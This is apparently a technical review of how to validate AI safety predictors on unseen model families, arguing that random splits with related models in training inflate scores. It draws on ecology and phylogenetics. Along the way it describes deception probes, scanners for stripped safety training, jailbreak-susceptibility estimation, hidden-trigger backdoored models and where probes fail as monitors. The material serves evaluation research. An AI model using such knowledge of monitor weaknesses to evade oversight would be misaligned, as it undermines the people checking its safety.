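# Grouped and blocked validation of AI safety predictors on unseen model families

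## Safety predictors and the claim that they work on new models

A safety predictor is a rule or fitted statistical model that estimates how safely an AI model will behave without running the full safety test. It might estimate the share of harmful requests that a language model refuses, how easily an attacker can get around those refusals, or whether a particular answer is a lie. The predictor uses data that is easier to collect, such as a handful of the model's answers, its test scores before some modification, or its activations, which are the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes text. Researchers fit a predictor on models whose safety they have already measured, then apply it to models whose safety nobody has measured. The predictor's value depends on how accurate it is on these new models, and "a new model" can mean anything from a compressed copy of one already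 measured to the first release from an unknown developer.

### Predictors for whole models and for single answers

Some predictors produce one number for a whole model. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, estimate how often jailbreaks, prompts that users write to get prohibited output, succeed against a given model. Measuring that rate in full took 2,622 prompts per model. To estimate it with fewer, they send the new model a small random sample of those prompts, convert the responses into vectors, and place the model on a map where models that answer alike lie close together. A regression fitted on models already tested predicts the success rate from the model's map position. The final estimate is a weighted average of this prediction and the success rate on the sample. With 50 prompts instead of 2,622,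 this method identified the most susceptible quarter of models with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.94, where 1 is perfect.

Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, uses activations and needs no generated answers at all. The scanner feeds a model paired prompts, such as a request to build an explosive device and a request to build a birdhouse. It finds the direction in activation space that runs from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one, and measures how far apart the two groups lie along it:

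separation = (mean of harmful − mean of harmless) / pooled standard deviation

Low separation suggests that the model never had safety training or that someone removed it. The scan takes 10 to 40 seconds. Across 14 models, separation correlated only loosely with the rate of harmful compliance (−0.546), and one "uncensored" model with high separation complied with 97 percent of the harmful requests. Another whole-model predictor picks out which compressed copies of a model need a full retest.

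Other predictors score single answers, prompts or internal states. The most common is the linear probe. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) uses one to detect harmful requests. To build a probe, researchers record the activation vector x at a chosen layer for a few hundred labelled examples, then fit a weight vector w and an offset b. The probe's score for each new input is w · x + b. A deception probe is built the same way with different labels. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the model processes the same factual statement once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to deceive, and the probe is trained to separate the two sets of activations.

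Researchers usually grade such classifiers by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Three unsafe answers and two safe ones make six pairs; if the unsafe answer scores higher in five of them, the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1, and a value near 0 means the ranking is reversed. AUROC measures only ranking, but a working monitor also needs a threshold. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents reached an AUROC of 0.979, yet it caught only 56.8 percent of cases at a threshold that raised false alarms on 2 percent of neutral turns, and 18.9 percent at a threshold that raised them on 1 percent.

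### Cost, and the number of models to test

Full tests are expensive and must be repeated for every new model. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents on coding, web and science tasks, spent about $40,000 to run nine models once through nine benchmarks, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Running everything eight times, enough for reasonably reliable statistics, would cost about $320,000. Those benchmarks measure ability rather than safety, but the cost of a safety test that takes agents through long tasks also grows with each model and each repeated run. Testing time is short too. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some outside testers said they now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release.

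There are too many open models for anyone to run a full safety evaluation on each one. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main site for sharing them, counted more than two million public models in 2025. The company later counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day in the first seven months of 2026, according to Constellation Research.

For answer-level predictors, the saving recurs with every conversation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that using a second language model to monitor all traffic could double the cost of a service. A probe instead reuses activations that the monitored model already computes. Google has deployed such probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. But a probe needs labelled activations from the model it monitors, so its owner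 would like to use it on the next release instead of fitting a new one.

### Cross-validation from the beginning

A predictor tends to perform well on the data used to fit it, because fitting adapts it to noise in those data as well as to real patterns. A fair test needs cases that were not used in fitting. When cases are scarce, cross-validation allows each case to be used for both fitting and testing, in different rounds.

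This example uses six invented models. The quick test measures the percentage of 20 harmful prompts that a model refuses, and the full test does the same with several thousand prompts. A checkpoint is one saved set of trained weights.

| Row | Family | Checkpoint | Precision | Quick test | Full test | Fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alder | Alder-chat | 16-bit | 95 | 91 | 1 |
| 2 | Alder | Alder-chat | 4-bit | 90 | 84 | 2 |
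| 3 | Alder | Alder-code | 16-bit | 80 | 75 | 3 |
| 4 | Birch | Birch-chat | 16-bit | 70 | 72 | 1 |
| 5 | Birch | Birch-chat | 4-bit | 65 | 66 | 3 |
| 6 | Cedar | Cedar-chat | 16-bit | 85 | 85 | 2 |

The predictor is deliberately crude. It estimates a model's full score by adding the average gap between full and quick scores among the training models to that model's quick score. Three-fold cross-validation first sets aside fold 1, which contains rows 1 and 4. The gaps in the other four rows are −6, −5, +1 and 0, which average −2.5, so the predictions for rows 1 and 4 are 92.5 and 67.5. These miss by 1.5 and 4.5 points. The procedure then repeats for fold 2 and fold 3, recalculating the average gap from the remaining rows each time. Each row is tested exactly once, and the average miss over the six rows is 3.0 points.

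The 3.0 is an estimate of expected loss, which *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) writes as R(f) = E[L(Y, f(X))]. Here f is the predictor, L is the size of its error, and the input X and outcome Y come from the population in which people will use the predictor. The average over test rows estimates R(f) only if those rows are related to the training rows in the same way that future cases will be. In the invented table, row 1 went to the test set while row 2, the same checkpoint at lower precision, stayed in training. The 3.0 therefore estimates the loss on new models when many of them have a near-copy in the training data. Reshuffling the folds a hundred times and averaging would make the estimate more stable, but it would still apply only to that situation. Baygin and colleagues make this point about medical recordings, where repeating a validation on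 known patients does not show how well a model works on new ones.

### How models and answers nest

Rows of data in this field are nested in several levels of groups. A family such as Qwen contains several base models, the networks produced by the first and largest stage of training. Each base model leads to several checkpoints, each checkpoint may be available in several compressed versions, and each version produces answers, often several to the same prompt.

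Three operations create most of the layers. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, more specific data set, for instance to turn a base model into a chat assistant. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits, say 4 instead of 16, which saves memory but changes the weights slightly.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced the family tree of IBM's Granite 3.1 and found 146 derivatives over five generations. The base model had eighteen direct children, of which five were fine-tunes and the rest were quantizations. Only two of the fine-tunes had descendants. A data set of all 147 models would look large but contain only one base model.

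Safety behaviour appears to follow these trees to some extent. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal and compliance were more stable within families than across them, although it covered too few generations per family for statistical significance. If so, a test model is easier to predict when the training set includes its relatives, and the number of rows overstates the evidence. Baygin and colleagues describe the same problem in medicine, where 600 brain recordings from 30 people count as 30 independent units for a claim about new people. Likewise, ten thousand answers from four models count as four units for a claim about new models.

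The nesting is imperfect. Testers generally give every model the same prompts, so two answers can be related because they share a prompt or because they share a model. Distillation also links families. The distilled models in Tsatsos's study started from Qwen or Llama weights, but DeepSeek trained them further on 800,000 samples curated with its own R1 model.

### Four things that "it generalizes" can mean

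A claim that a predictor generalizes is incomplete unless it specifies the level of the nesting at which new cases will appear. Each level requires its own data split.

| Claim | Held out for testing | Allowed in training |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts | Every answer to the held-out prompts and their close variants | The same models on other prompts |
| New versions of known models | Whole compressed copies or minor updates | Other versions of the same checkpoint |
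| New models of known families | A checkpoint or base model with all its versions | Its parents and siblings |
| New families | Every model in the family | Other families only |

Most probe studies test generalization to new prompts, which seems a more modest claim than generalization to new models but still requires care to test. Tsatsos works with XSTest, a set of prompts in which "How can I kill a Python process?" has a counterpart about killing a person. A random split could put one in the training set and the other in the test set. Tsatsos instead merges the 18 prompt types into eight groups that keep each safe type with its unsafe counterpart, and holds out one group at a time. A probe that succeeds on one set of prompts may also fail on another, even when the model stays the same. Kramár and colleagues found that probes fitted on short inputs failed on long ones. In *The Truth Was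 Never Gone* (2026), truth probes fitted only on contexts where the model was expected to answer truthfully scored an AUROC near zero on deceptive contexts. In the training contexts, the true answer was always the same as the answer the task prescribed, so it was impossible to tell from the training data which of the two the probe had learned to read.

For whole-model predictors, the corresponding test uses new kinds of attack. Helm and colleagues mapped their models with prompts from one category of harm and used the map to predict attack success rates in the other categories. Whichever category they started from, the predictions were more accurate than simply using the average over models.

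New versions of known models are the easiest test for a predictor to pass because they may hardly differ from their parents. Tsatsos left reinforcement-learning checkpoints out of the main study because their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of the base model. A probe that still works on such a checkpoint has only been shown to tolerate a very small change. Heavy quantization can be a harsher test, and studies that use it should report how much it changes the model.

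When a predictor is tested on new models from known families, the held-out checkpoint is a distinct model, but the predictor's training set includes its relatives. For each of four base models, Tsatsos fitted a probe on the base and applied it unchanged to the chat model and the distilled reasoning model derived from it. The changes in AUROC on XSTest ranged from −0.011 to +0.027. This is good evidence that a probe can still work after fine-tuning and distillation, but it covers only descendants of the base model the probe was fitted on. *RAS* (2026) has a similar scope. It calibrates a whole-model safety score on variants of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B, then tests it on 18 further variants of the same three models. It uses "family" to mean one architecture and its variants.

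Some studies validate at this level unintentionally. Messenger leaves out one model at a time and reports 71 percent accuracy (10 of 14). Nine of the 14 are Llama models or their derivatives and three are Gemmas, so only the one Qwen and the one Mistral were tested with thresholds set without a related model. Helm and colleagues split 79 models at random into 50 for training and 29 for testing, which leaves many test models with a training model from the same provider. They do, however, compare their method with the average score of the training models from the same provider, a useful check on how much the provider's name alone would predict.

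Only a split that holds out a whole family tests whether the predictor works on new families. In the invented table, holding out Alder, Birch and Cedar in turn raises the average miss from 3.0 points to 5.15, because the predictor can no longer use a family's typical gap, learned from its other members. The difference can be larger with real models. MacDiarmid and colleagues, whom Tsatsos quotes, built models that misbehave when a hidden trigger appears. The directions they used to detect this carried over between models with the same base, but not between models with different bases.

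A probe faces an extra obstacle on a new model family because its weights are tied to the coordinates of one model's activations, and those coordinates have different meanings in another family. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) addresses this by describing each input by its angles to a fixed set of anchor examples that every model can process. Its pool for safety monitoring has two Llamas, three Qwens and a Mistral, and each model serves as the target in turn. When the target is a Qwen, two of the five available probes come from other Qwens, so the average over all five mixes within-family and cross-family transfer. Bakker and Louizos also test on models from families outside the pool, after choosing the probe using only the pool. Whether a probe transferred to these models depended on the task.

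## How related models inflate a validation score

In the invented table of Alder, Birch and Cedar models, holding out whole families raised the average prediction error from 3.0 points to 5.15. The size of such a gap depends mainly on how much of the variation in safety lies between families rather than within them.

### A predictor that knows only the family

Suppose that each model's safety score is a sum of three parts:

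score = overall mean + family effect + model-specific part

The family effect is the same for every model in a family and has variance τ² across families. The model-specific part has variance σ². All these effects are independent, and the data set contains F families of m models each. This is a random-intercept model, which Yuval and Rosset (2025) use in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models* as their basic example of data on which ordinary cross-validation can go wrong.

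A predictor that has learned nothing about what makes a model safe could still identify a model's family and return the average score of that family's other members.

If the test set contains a single model, its m − 1 siblings stay in the training set. Their average includes the same family effect as the score to be predicted, so the family effect cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Two sources of error remain: the test model's own part, with variance σ², and the averaged parts of its siblings, with variance σ²/(m − 1). The expected squared error is

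σ² (1 + 1/(m − 1))

If the test set contains the whole family, the predictor has no siblings to average and can return only the mean of the other F − 1 families. The family effect no longer cancels. It adds τ², and the average of the other family effects adds τ²/(F − 1). The model-specific parts add σ² for the test model and σ²/((F − 1)m) for the average over all the training models. The expected squared error becomes

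τ² (1 + 1/(F − 1)) + σ² (1 + 1/((F − 1)m))

With τ² = 0.8, σ² = 0.2 and eight families of six models, the first error is 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24, and the second is 0.914 + 0.205, or about 1.12. The total variance is 1, so R², which is one minus the error divided by the total variance, falls from 0.76 on the first split to about −0.12 on the second. A negative R² means that the predictor does worse than predicting the true overall mean for every model. Here it does slightly worse because seven families give only a rough estimate of that mean. The predictor looks strong on the first split even though it contains no information about what makes a model safe.

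The gap shrinks as the family effect gets weaker. Throughout the following table, the total variance is 1 and there are eight families of six models each.

| τ² | σ² | Error, siblings in training | Error, family held out | R², siblings in training | R², family held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 1.12 | 0.76 | −0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.08 | 0.40 | −0.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 1.05 | 0.04 | −0.05 |
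| 0 | 1 | 1.20 | 1.02 | −0.20 | −0.02 |

The two errors are equal when τ² is about 0.13. Below that, knowing the family increases the error, because the average of five siblings is noisier than the average of 42 unrelated models.

Collecting more models per family does not improve prediction on unseen families. With 100 models in each of the eight families and τ² back at 0.8, R² rises to 0.80 when the training set includes models from the same family, but stays at −0.11 when the whole family is held out. Adding more families raises the held-out R² towards zero, but never above it.

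The derivation also favors the predictor by assuming that it predicts the overall mean for a model from an unknown family. Many predictors would instead match the new model to the known family it resembles and return that family's average. If the resemblance is unrelated to safety, the error includes both families' effects. With an average over five models, the mean squared error is 2τ² + σ²(1 + 1/5) = 1.84, for an R² of −0.84. Yuval and Rosset's general result gives the same answer. They show that cross-validation understates the true squared error by twice the amount by which the covariance of prediction and outcome during cross-validation (here 0.8) exceeds their covariance when the predictor is in use (here 0). The shortfall is therefore 1.6, which is the difference between the cross-validation error of 0.24 and the true error of 1.84.

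### How strong family effects are in practice

*The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (Bosnjakovic, 2026) allows a rough estimate of τ² for real models. It scored 18 models from six developers on 18 behavioural dimensions, most of them failings such as sycophancy or false balance. On each dimension, it compared the standard deviation of the developers' averages with the typical standard deviation among one developer's models. The ratio ranged from 0.84 for false balance to 2.09 for moral sycophancy. With about three models per developer, the variance of the developers' averages still includes about a third of σ². After subtracting that third, the intraclass correlation, which is τ² as a share of the total variance, ranges from about 27 percent to 80 percent. The worked example is near the top of this range. At the bottom, a predictor that used only the developer's identity would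 score an R² of roughly 0.12 with sibling models in the training set.

These figures are approximate, partly because they use a single σ² for all families, although developers differ in how alike their models are. On a five-point scale for false balance, Anthropic's three models were within 0.05 points of one another, while Meta's spanned 0.89 points, mostly because of one small Llama model.

Model families may not be independent of each other. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) compared the errors of language models that judged factual claims. A Gemma judge and a large Qwen judge had more similar errors than two Qwen judges of different sizes. If safety scores follow the same pattern, a split that holds out every Qwen model may still leave a close match in the training set. Even this stricter split would then overestimate how well the predictor works on an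 unfamiliar model.

Relatives in the training set do not always produce a clear gain, however. In *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics*, Shulman (2026) trained neural networks on recordings of a 27-gram drone to predict its flight. In one condition, he replaced a quarter of the training data with segments from the test flights and changed nothing else. The contamination was severe, since nine in ten of the added segments overlapped with the stretches under test. The apparent error one second ahead fell by 12.1 percent, from 0.299 to 0.262 metres, but the 95 percent interval for the difference ran from −0.0735 to +0.0011 metres, so the result failed the criterion he had set in advance. Predictions half a second and two seconds ahead did show a clear difference. Anyone who suspects inflation in a safety predictor should therefore measure it by running both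 splits on the same data.

### Three routes to the same inflation

A safety predictor's features may contain information about a model's family even when family is not itself a feature. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) asks models for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a sound", counts how often each model gives each answer, and attributes new answers to the model most likely to have produced them. Among 94 models with 27 family labels, this method used 40 answers to identify the family 96.0 percent of the time and the exact model 92.5 percent of the time. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), a logistic regression on the vector representation of a single longer output identified the family with 80.4 percent accuracy and the exact model with 49.6 percent.

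Helm and colleagues' map of models uses similar vectors. Two models may be neighbours on it because they are equally easy to jailbreak, or because one company trained both. A predictor fitted to such features can end up predicting roughly the family average, even if nobody intended it. Researchers can check whether the predictor's inputs identify a model's family by training a classifier to name the family from them. High accuracy shows only that this shortcut is available, so researchers also need to test the predictor on held-out families to find out whether it relies on the shortcut.

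A feature can also mislead when every family is equally safe on average. Suppose a feature x has mean 0 and variance 1, and safety equals x plus noise in half of the families and −x plus noise in the other half, where the noise has variance 0.2. With siblings in the training set, a flexible predictor that can tell the families apart learns the right sign for each, and its error approaches 0.2. For a new family, the sign is unknown, and a predictor that assumes it is positive has an error of 0.2 if that is correct and 4.2 if it is not, or 2.2 on average. Ignoring x would give an error of 1.2. Comparing family averages would not reveal the problem, because τ² is zero in this example.

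Pooling the families also hides sign reversals between them. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) explains that data from many families make an estimate more precise, but the estimate then averages effects that may differ, and fitting a separate effect for each family takes more data per family than researchers usually have. Such sign reversals also occur among quantized models.

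*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* measured how often models refuse harmless prompts and how often they comply with harmful ones. Its figures show that a rule drawn from a few model families can easily fail on the next one.

| Model | Refuses harmless prompts | Complies with harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
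| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Someone who had tested only the first three families would wrongly conclude that overcautious models are safe and permissive ones dangerous. Qwen is permissive and safe, while Airavata refuses more harmless prompts than any of the others but still complies with more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Across all 21 models in the audit, the correlation between the two rates was −0.03. If the data included a dozen variants from each of the first three families, a random split would repeatedly confirm the false rule.

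Tuning makes the problem worse, because researchers try many versions of a predictor, with different features, layers or settings, and keep the one that scores best in validation. The family-average predictor has an error of 0.24 on the random split and 1.12 on the other. A second predictor, which measures something related to safety in every family, has an error of 0.40 on both. A researcher who tunes on the random split will discard the second predictor. Trying more versions raises the chance that one of them exploits family identity well enough to score best.

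Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured two parts of this process on 2,047 tabular data sets. Choosing the best of ten configurations by their test scores raised the reported AUROC by 0.040 on average, and raised it in 92 percent of the data sets. In another experiment, copying test rows into the training data raised the scores of every learning method, especially the flexible ones. An unrestricted decision tree, which can memorize single rows, gained 0.011 more than logistic regression when 5 percent of rows were duplicates and 0.064 more when 30 percent were. A lightly quantized copy of a model is nearly a duplicate row, while a sibling from another generation is much less similar. Roth leaves open how far his figures apply to grouped data, so they indicate the direction of the effect there but not its size.

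### Felsenstein's argument about species

Biologists faced the same difficulty when they compared traits across species, for example to find out whether brain size increases in proportion to body size. They usually plotted one point per species and fitted a line. Felsenstein (1985), in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, objected that species are not independent data points, because related species have inherited much of their similarity.

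His first example has eight species that form four pairs of close relatives. An ordinary regression on eight points has six degrees of freedom, because two are used to fit the line's slope and intercept. But the two members of each pair are almost the same point, so the true number is closer to two. A significance test based on six will produce too many false positives.

In a second, more extreme example, Felsenstein imagined 40 species in two groups of 20 and generated two traits that evolved independently of each other. An ordinary regression still showed a significant relationship between the traits, although there was none within either group. The whole trend came from the difference between the two group averages, and a straight line fits any two points perfectly. By his reckoning, the 40 species counted as about three independent points. A rank correlation, which makes fewer assumptions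 about the data, also came close to significance. Drawing species at random would not have helped, because the pool itself consisted of two clusters.

A study might test whether activation size predicts refusal using 20 derivatives of one Llama base model and 20 derivatives of one Qwen base model. If the Llama base model refuses more harmful requests than the Qwen and, for unrelated reasons, has larger activations at some layer, the derivatives will inherit both differences. This inheritance is more literal than in biology, because each derivative begins as a copy of its parent's weights. Activation size will then appear to predict refusal across the 40 models. Cross-validation on random splits will seem to confirm this, because derivatives of both base models appear in both the training and test sets.

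Arcadia Science's *Phylogenies and biological foundation models* (2025) applies the argument to machine learning models of proteins and genomes. One example is ProGen3, a protein model whose developers trained versions on data with looser or stricter limits on similar sequences. The looser version had a lower loss on validation proteins, and the difference grew from 0.076 for proteins 30 percent similar to the training data to 0.329 for those 90 percent similar. A validation set full of close relatives would have made the looser version look much better than it was on unfamiliar proteins.

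Felsenstein made an exception for traits that adapt to current conditions almost at once. Ancestry leaves no trace in such traits, so species can count as independent. He doubted that this happens often. It is conceivable for some traits of AI models, since a developer can add or remove a model's refusals in a single round of fine-tuning. In the derivation, τ² would then be close to zero. Whether it is depends on the safety outcome, as Bosnjakovic's range of 27 to 80 percent suggests.

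His remedy is to compare relatives with each other. The difference between two sister species depends only on what happened after they separated, so differences from separate pairs are independent. Eight species on a fully known family tree yield seven such comparisons. When the tree is uncertain, a biologist can still compare two seals, two whales and two bats, and count the pairs in which the species with the larger body also has the larger brain. He admitted that this wastes at least half of the data.

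The same count works for a safety predictor, using two checkpoints from each of eight families and counting the pairs in which the checkpoint scored as safer really is safer. A predictor that used only family membership would give both checkpoints the same score or order them at random, and random ordering has a 1 in 256 chance of getting all eight pairs right. The count also exposes a feature whose sign varies between families, because pairs from some families will consistently be ordered backwards. It cannot show whether the predictor gets the overall level of an unknown family right, which τ² makes difficult.

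### A random split can also favour the wrong predictor

Inflated validation scores do more harm when some candidates' scores are inflated more than others, because the best predictor may no longer rank first. Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026) give an example of this in *Refnd*. For 11,059 peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, they predicted the amount needed to stop the bacterium *E. coli* from growing. Peptides come in families with similar sequences and similar potency. The researchers used a fixed protein language model to convert each peptide into 960 numbers, then fitted both a linear regression and a small neural network to those numbers.

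They compared three ways of splitting the data. The first was random. The second clustered similar sequences with MMseqs2, a standard program, and kept each cluster on one side of the split. The third used their own program, Refnd, which links peptides whose sequences are at least about half identical, keeps linked groups together, and deletes any training peptide that still has a link to the test set. All three methods used training sets of the same size, and the team repeated everything ten times. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured potency.

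| Split | Linear regression | Neural network | Network's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.599 | 0.664 | +0.065 |
| MMseqs2 clusters | 0.553 | 0.575 | +0.022 |
| Refnd | 0.516 | 0.505 | −0.011 |

The neural network clearly beats the linear model on the random split but loses its lead on the strict split. The linear model's small advantage there means little, because results varied by almost 0.04 between repetitions. A team that chose by the random split would have deployed the more complicated predictor expecting a correlation of 0.66, but obtained about 0.51 on new families, no better than the simple one. MMseqs2 missed some related pairs, and its row still shows part of the inflation.

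Lavertu and colleagues attribute the whole drop to leakage, but the strict split also changes which peptides are in the test set, and some may be harder to predict. Breaking down the results of one random split partly avoids this problem, because the same fitted models are tested on both groups of peptides. For the 1,494 test peptides with a very close relative in training, the correlations were 0.631 for the linear model and 0.729 for the network. For the 231 without a relative above the 50 percent threshold, they were 0.448 and 0.498. The network's lead was about half as large on the second group, so some of it may have been genuine, though this is hard to tell from 231 peptides.

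Safety researchers face the same choice whenever they compare a linear probe with a larger classifier. The peptide results are a reason to distrust a flexible method's advantage until it also appears when the data are split by family.

### When family resemblance is real information

Llama models resemble one another, and anyone estimating the safety of the next one should take the previous ones into account, so it may seem unfair to call any of this inflation. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* concludes that one model is reasonably representative of others with the same line of safety training. In its audit, refusals of harmless prompts on one benchmark rose only from 6.62 percent for Llama-2-7B to 8.61 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, and compliance with harmful prompts stayed below 0.12 percent.

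The statistical literature supports the objection only when future cases come from the same groups as the training data. *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* (2019) explains that an estimate of each group's effect then makes predictions more accurate, and that using it is legitimate. Yuval and Rosset prove that ordinary cross-validation is unbiased in this case, and they warn against the belief that correlated data always invalidate it. *Fast leave-one-cluster-out cross-validation using clustered Network Information Criterion (NICc)* (2024) describes leaving out single observations as overly optimistic when the new cases come from groups outside the training data.

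The score of 0.24 is correct for someone who will use the family-average predictor only on further models from the same eight families, and 1.12 is correct for someone who will use it only on models from new families. Even for a new model with a familiar family name, 0.24 may not be the right score. If a developer changes its safety training between generations, the old family effect may no longer apply, and the audit of refusals states that its data cannot show whether the stability it found will last.

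Most users will apply a predictor to models from both familiar and new families. If a quarter of the models belong to new families, the family-average predictor has an expected error of 0.75 × 0.24 + 0.25 × 1.12 = 0.46, which is worse than the other predictor's error of 0.40 for both groups. The family-average predictor is better only if less than about 18 percent of the models come from new families.

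## Choosing a split that matches the models to come

Whether the family-average predictor was worth using depended on how many future models would come from new families. Ecologists have long argued over a similar question. They measure something, such as the weight of wood in a forest, at a limited number of sites and use a fitted predictor to fill in the rest of the map. To test the predictor, they must decide which sites to hold out. In AI safety, the measured sites correspond to fully tested models, and the rest of the map corresponds to the prediction domain, the set of future models on which people will use the predictor.

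### Blocks and the range of autocorrelation

Nearby sites tend to have similar soil, climate and vegetation. Statisticians call this spatial autocorrelation and measure it with a variogram, a curve that plots half the average squared difference between two sites against the distance between them. The curve starts low, because neighbours are alike, and levels off at a distance called the range, beyond which two sites are no more alike than any other distant pair.

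In block cross-validation, the researcher divides the map into contiguous blocks and holds out whole blocks, so that most test sites have no close neighbour in the training set. Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, recommend it wherever data have structure in space, time, groups or ancestry. To find out how large the blocks should be, they generated 100 artificial landscapes of 50 by 50 cells and fitted a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to each. They measured each forest's true error on new data by applying it to the other 99 landscapes. Random splits underestimated this error. Blocked splits estimated it much more accurately, but the blocks had to be substantially wider than the range, the distance over which cells were correlated, which was about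 10 cells.

Blocks need the extra width because a site on the perimeter of a block is much closer to the training data than a site in the middle, as Mahoney, Johnson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches*. One remedy is to hold out a single site and create a buffer by deleting every training site within a fixed radius of it. In the experiment by Roberts and colleagues, a radius equal to the range was enough. Mahoney and colleagues compared five methods on landscapes of the same kind and got the best estimates by holding out a group of neighbouring sites with a buffer around it.

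The range can be estimated from the raw measurements or from the residuals, which are the predictor's errors. Roberts and colleagues start from the raw measurements, because a flexible predictor can fit the spatial pattern and leave residuals that look independent. They also treat the range as a minimum. When they predicted where Douglas firs grow in western North America, the residuals showed almost no autocorrelation beyond about 220 km, yet the AUROC kept falling as the distance between training and test sites increased well beyond that.

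Grouped data have no distance to plot, so Roberts and colleagues fit a random-intercept model, like the one used above to derive the effect of family membership, and block at least at the level that varies most. In one of their examples, a model predicts which habitats 43 elk choose. The model appeared to perform outstandingly under random splits of the position records. Holding out whole animals lowered the score and made it vary much more from fold to fold. Holding out sets of animals whose home ranges did not overlap lowered it no further, so the individual animal was the level that mattered. Researchers can make the same comparison with AI models. If holding out whole checkpoints raises the error, but holding out whole families raises it no further, the predictor was gaining little from sibling checkpoints.

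To test predictions about new species, Roberts and colleagues hold out branches of the family tree that divided at the same depth as the branch they want to predict. For AI models, this means holding out groups at the level where new cases will appear, as in the table of four claims above.

### The size of the gaps

A well-known example of the gap between random and blocked splits is a study of forest biomass in central Africa. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) used logging inventories of 11.8 million trees to calculate forest biomass in squares one kilometre wide. They fitted a random forest to satellite, climate and terrain data for those squares. Cross-validation with ten random folds gave an R² of 0.53 (here the squared correlation between predicted and measured biomass). Biomass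 was spatially correlated up to about 120 km, so they grouped the squares into 44 clusters up to 150 km across and held out one cluster at a time. R² fell to 0.14, and the root mean squared error rose from 56.5 to 77.5 tonnes per hectare, little better than the 82 they got by predicting the training average everywhere.

Ploton and colleagues also fitted a random forest using only each square's coordinates, and it did about as well as the one using all the satellite and climate data. When they used those data to predict the coordinates instead, the error was only about 25 km. The supposed predictors of biomass were largely indicating location. For AI models, the family-average predictor is the counterpart of the coordinates-only forest.

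Ludwig and colleagues (2023) found similar drops for two global maps, cited in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026). For the abundance of nematodes (small worms), R² fell from 0.46 with random folds to 0.19 with spatial folds. For specific leaf area (leaf area per unit of dry mass), it fell from 0.62 to 0.30.

A lower score is not necessarily more accurate, and none of these comparisons includes an independent measurement of the truth. *Foundation for unbiased cross-validation of spatio-temporal models for Species Distribution Modeling* (2025) does, checking several kinds of split against later data on a plant and a migratory fish. Random splits overstated the AUROC by up to 0.16, and blocks as wide as the measured range removed most of that bias.

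### The case against blocking

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) argue in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* that a map's accuracy is the average error over every location on it, many of which may lie close to a measured site. Blocking tests the predictor only on locations far from any training site, so it measures accuracy only where prediction is hardest.

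They tested this on a 928 by 1,642 km area of the Amazon basin, treating an existing biomass map as the truth so that they could calculate the real error of any prediction. They drew 500 training cells, fitted a random forest, estimated its error in several ways, and repeated this 500 times for each of three sampling designs. When the training cells were spread evenly or at random, ordinary random folds were nearly unbiased, while spatial folds and buffers both overstated the error. When the cells were clustered, random folds understated the error and the spatial methods still overstated it. The buffer overstated it severely in all three designs. Its radius was 350 km, slightly more than the range, so every test cell lost all the nearby training data that the predictor would have in use.

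Wadoux and colleagues see a conflict between two aims of spatial methods, which are to make the test data independent of the training data and to avoid testing the predictor under conditions absent from its training. Removing all the nearby sites achieves the first aim but works against the second, and they see no proper solution.

They recommend taking a probability sample once the map is finished. Researchers choose new locations at random, giving every location a known, nonzero chance of selection, then measure them and compare the results with the map. The resulting estimate of average squared error is unbiased regardless of autocorrelation. Some of the chosen locations will lie next to training sites, but this doesn't bias the estimate, because such locations appear in the sample in proportion to their share of the map.

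Rolf (2023), in *Evaluation challenges for geospatial ML*, argues that both camps can be right because they estimate different quantities. She writes map accuracy as A(D), where D is the population of locations for which people will use the map. Wadoux and colleagues want A(D) for a fixed region that contains the training sites. Ploton and colleagues worry about predictions far from any inventory, so their D is different.

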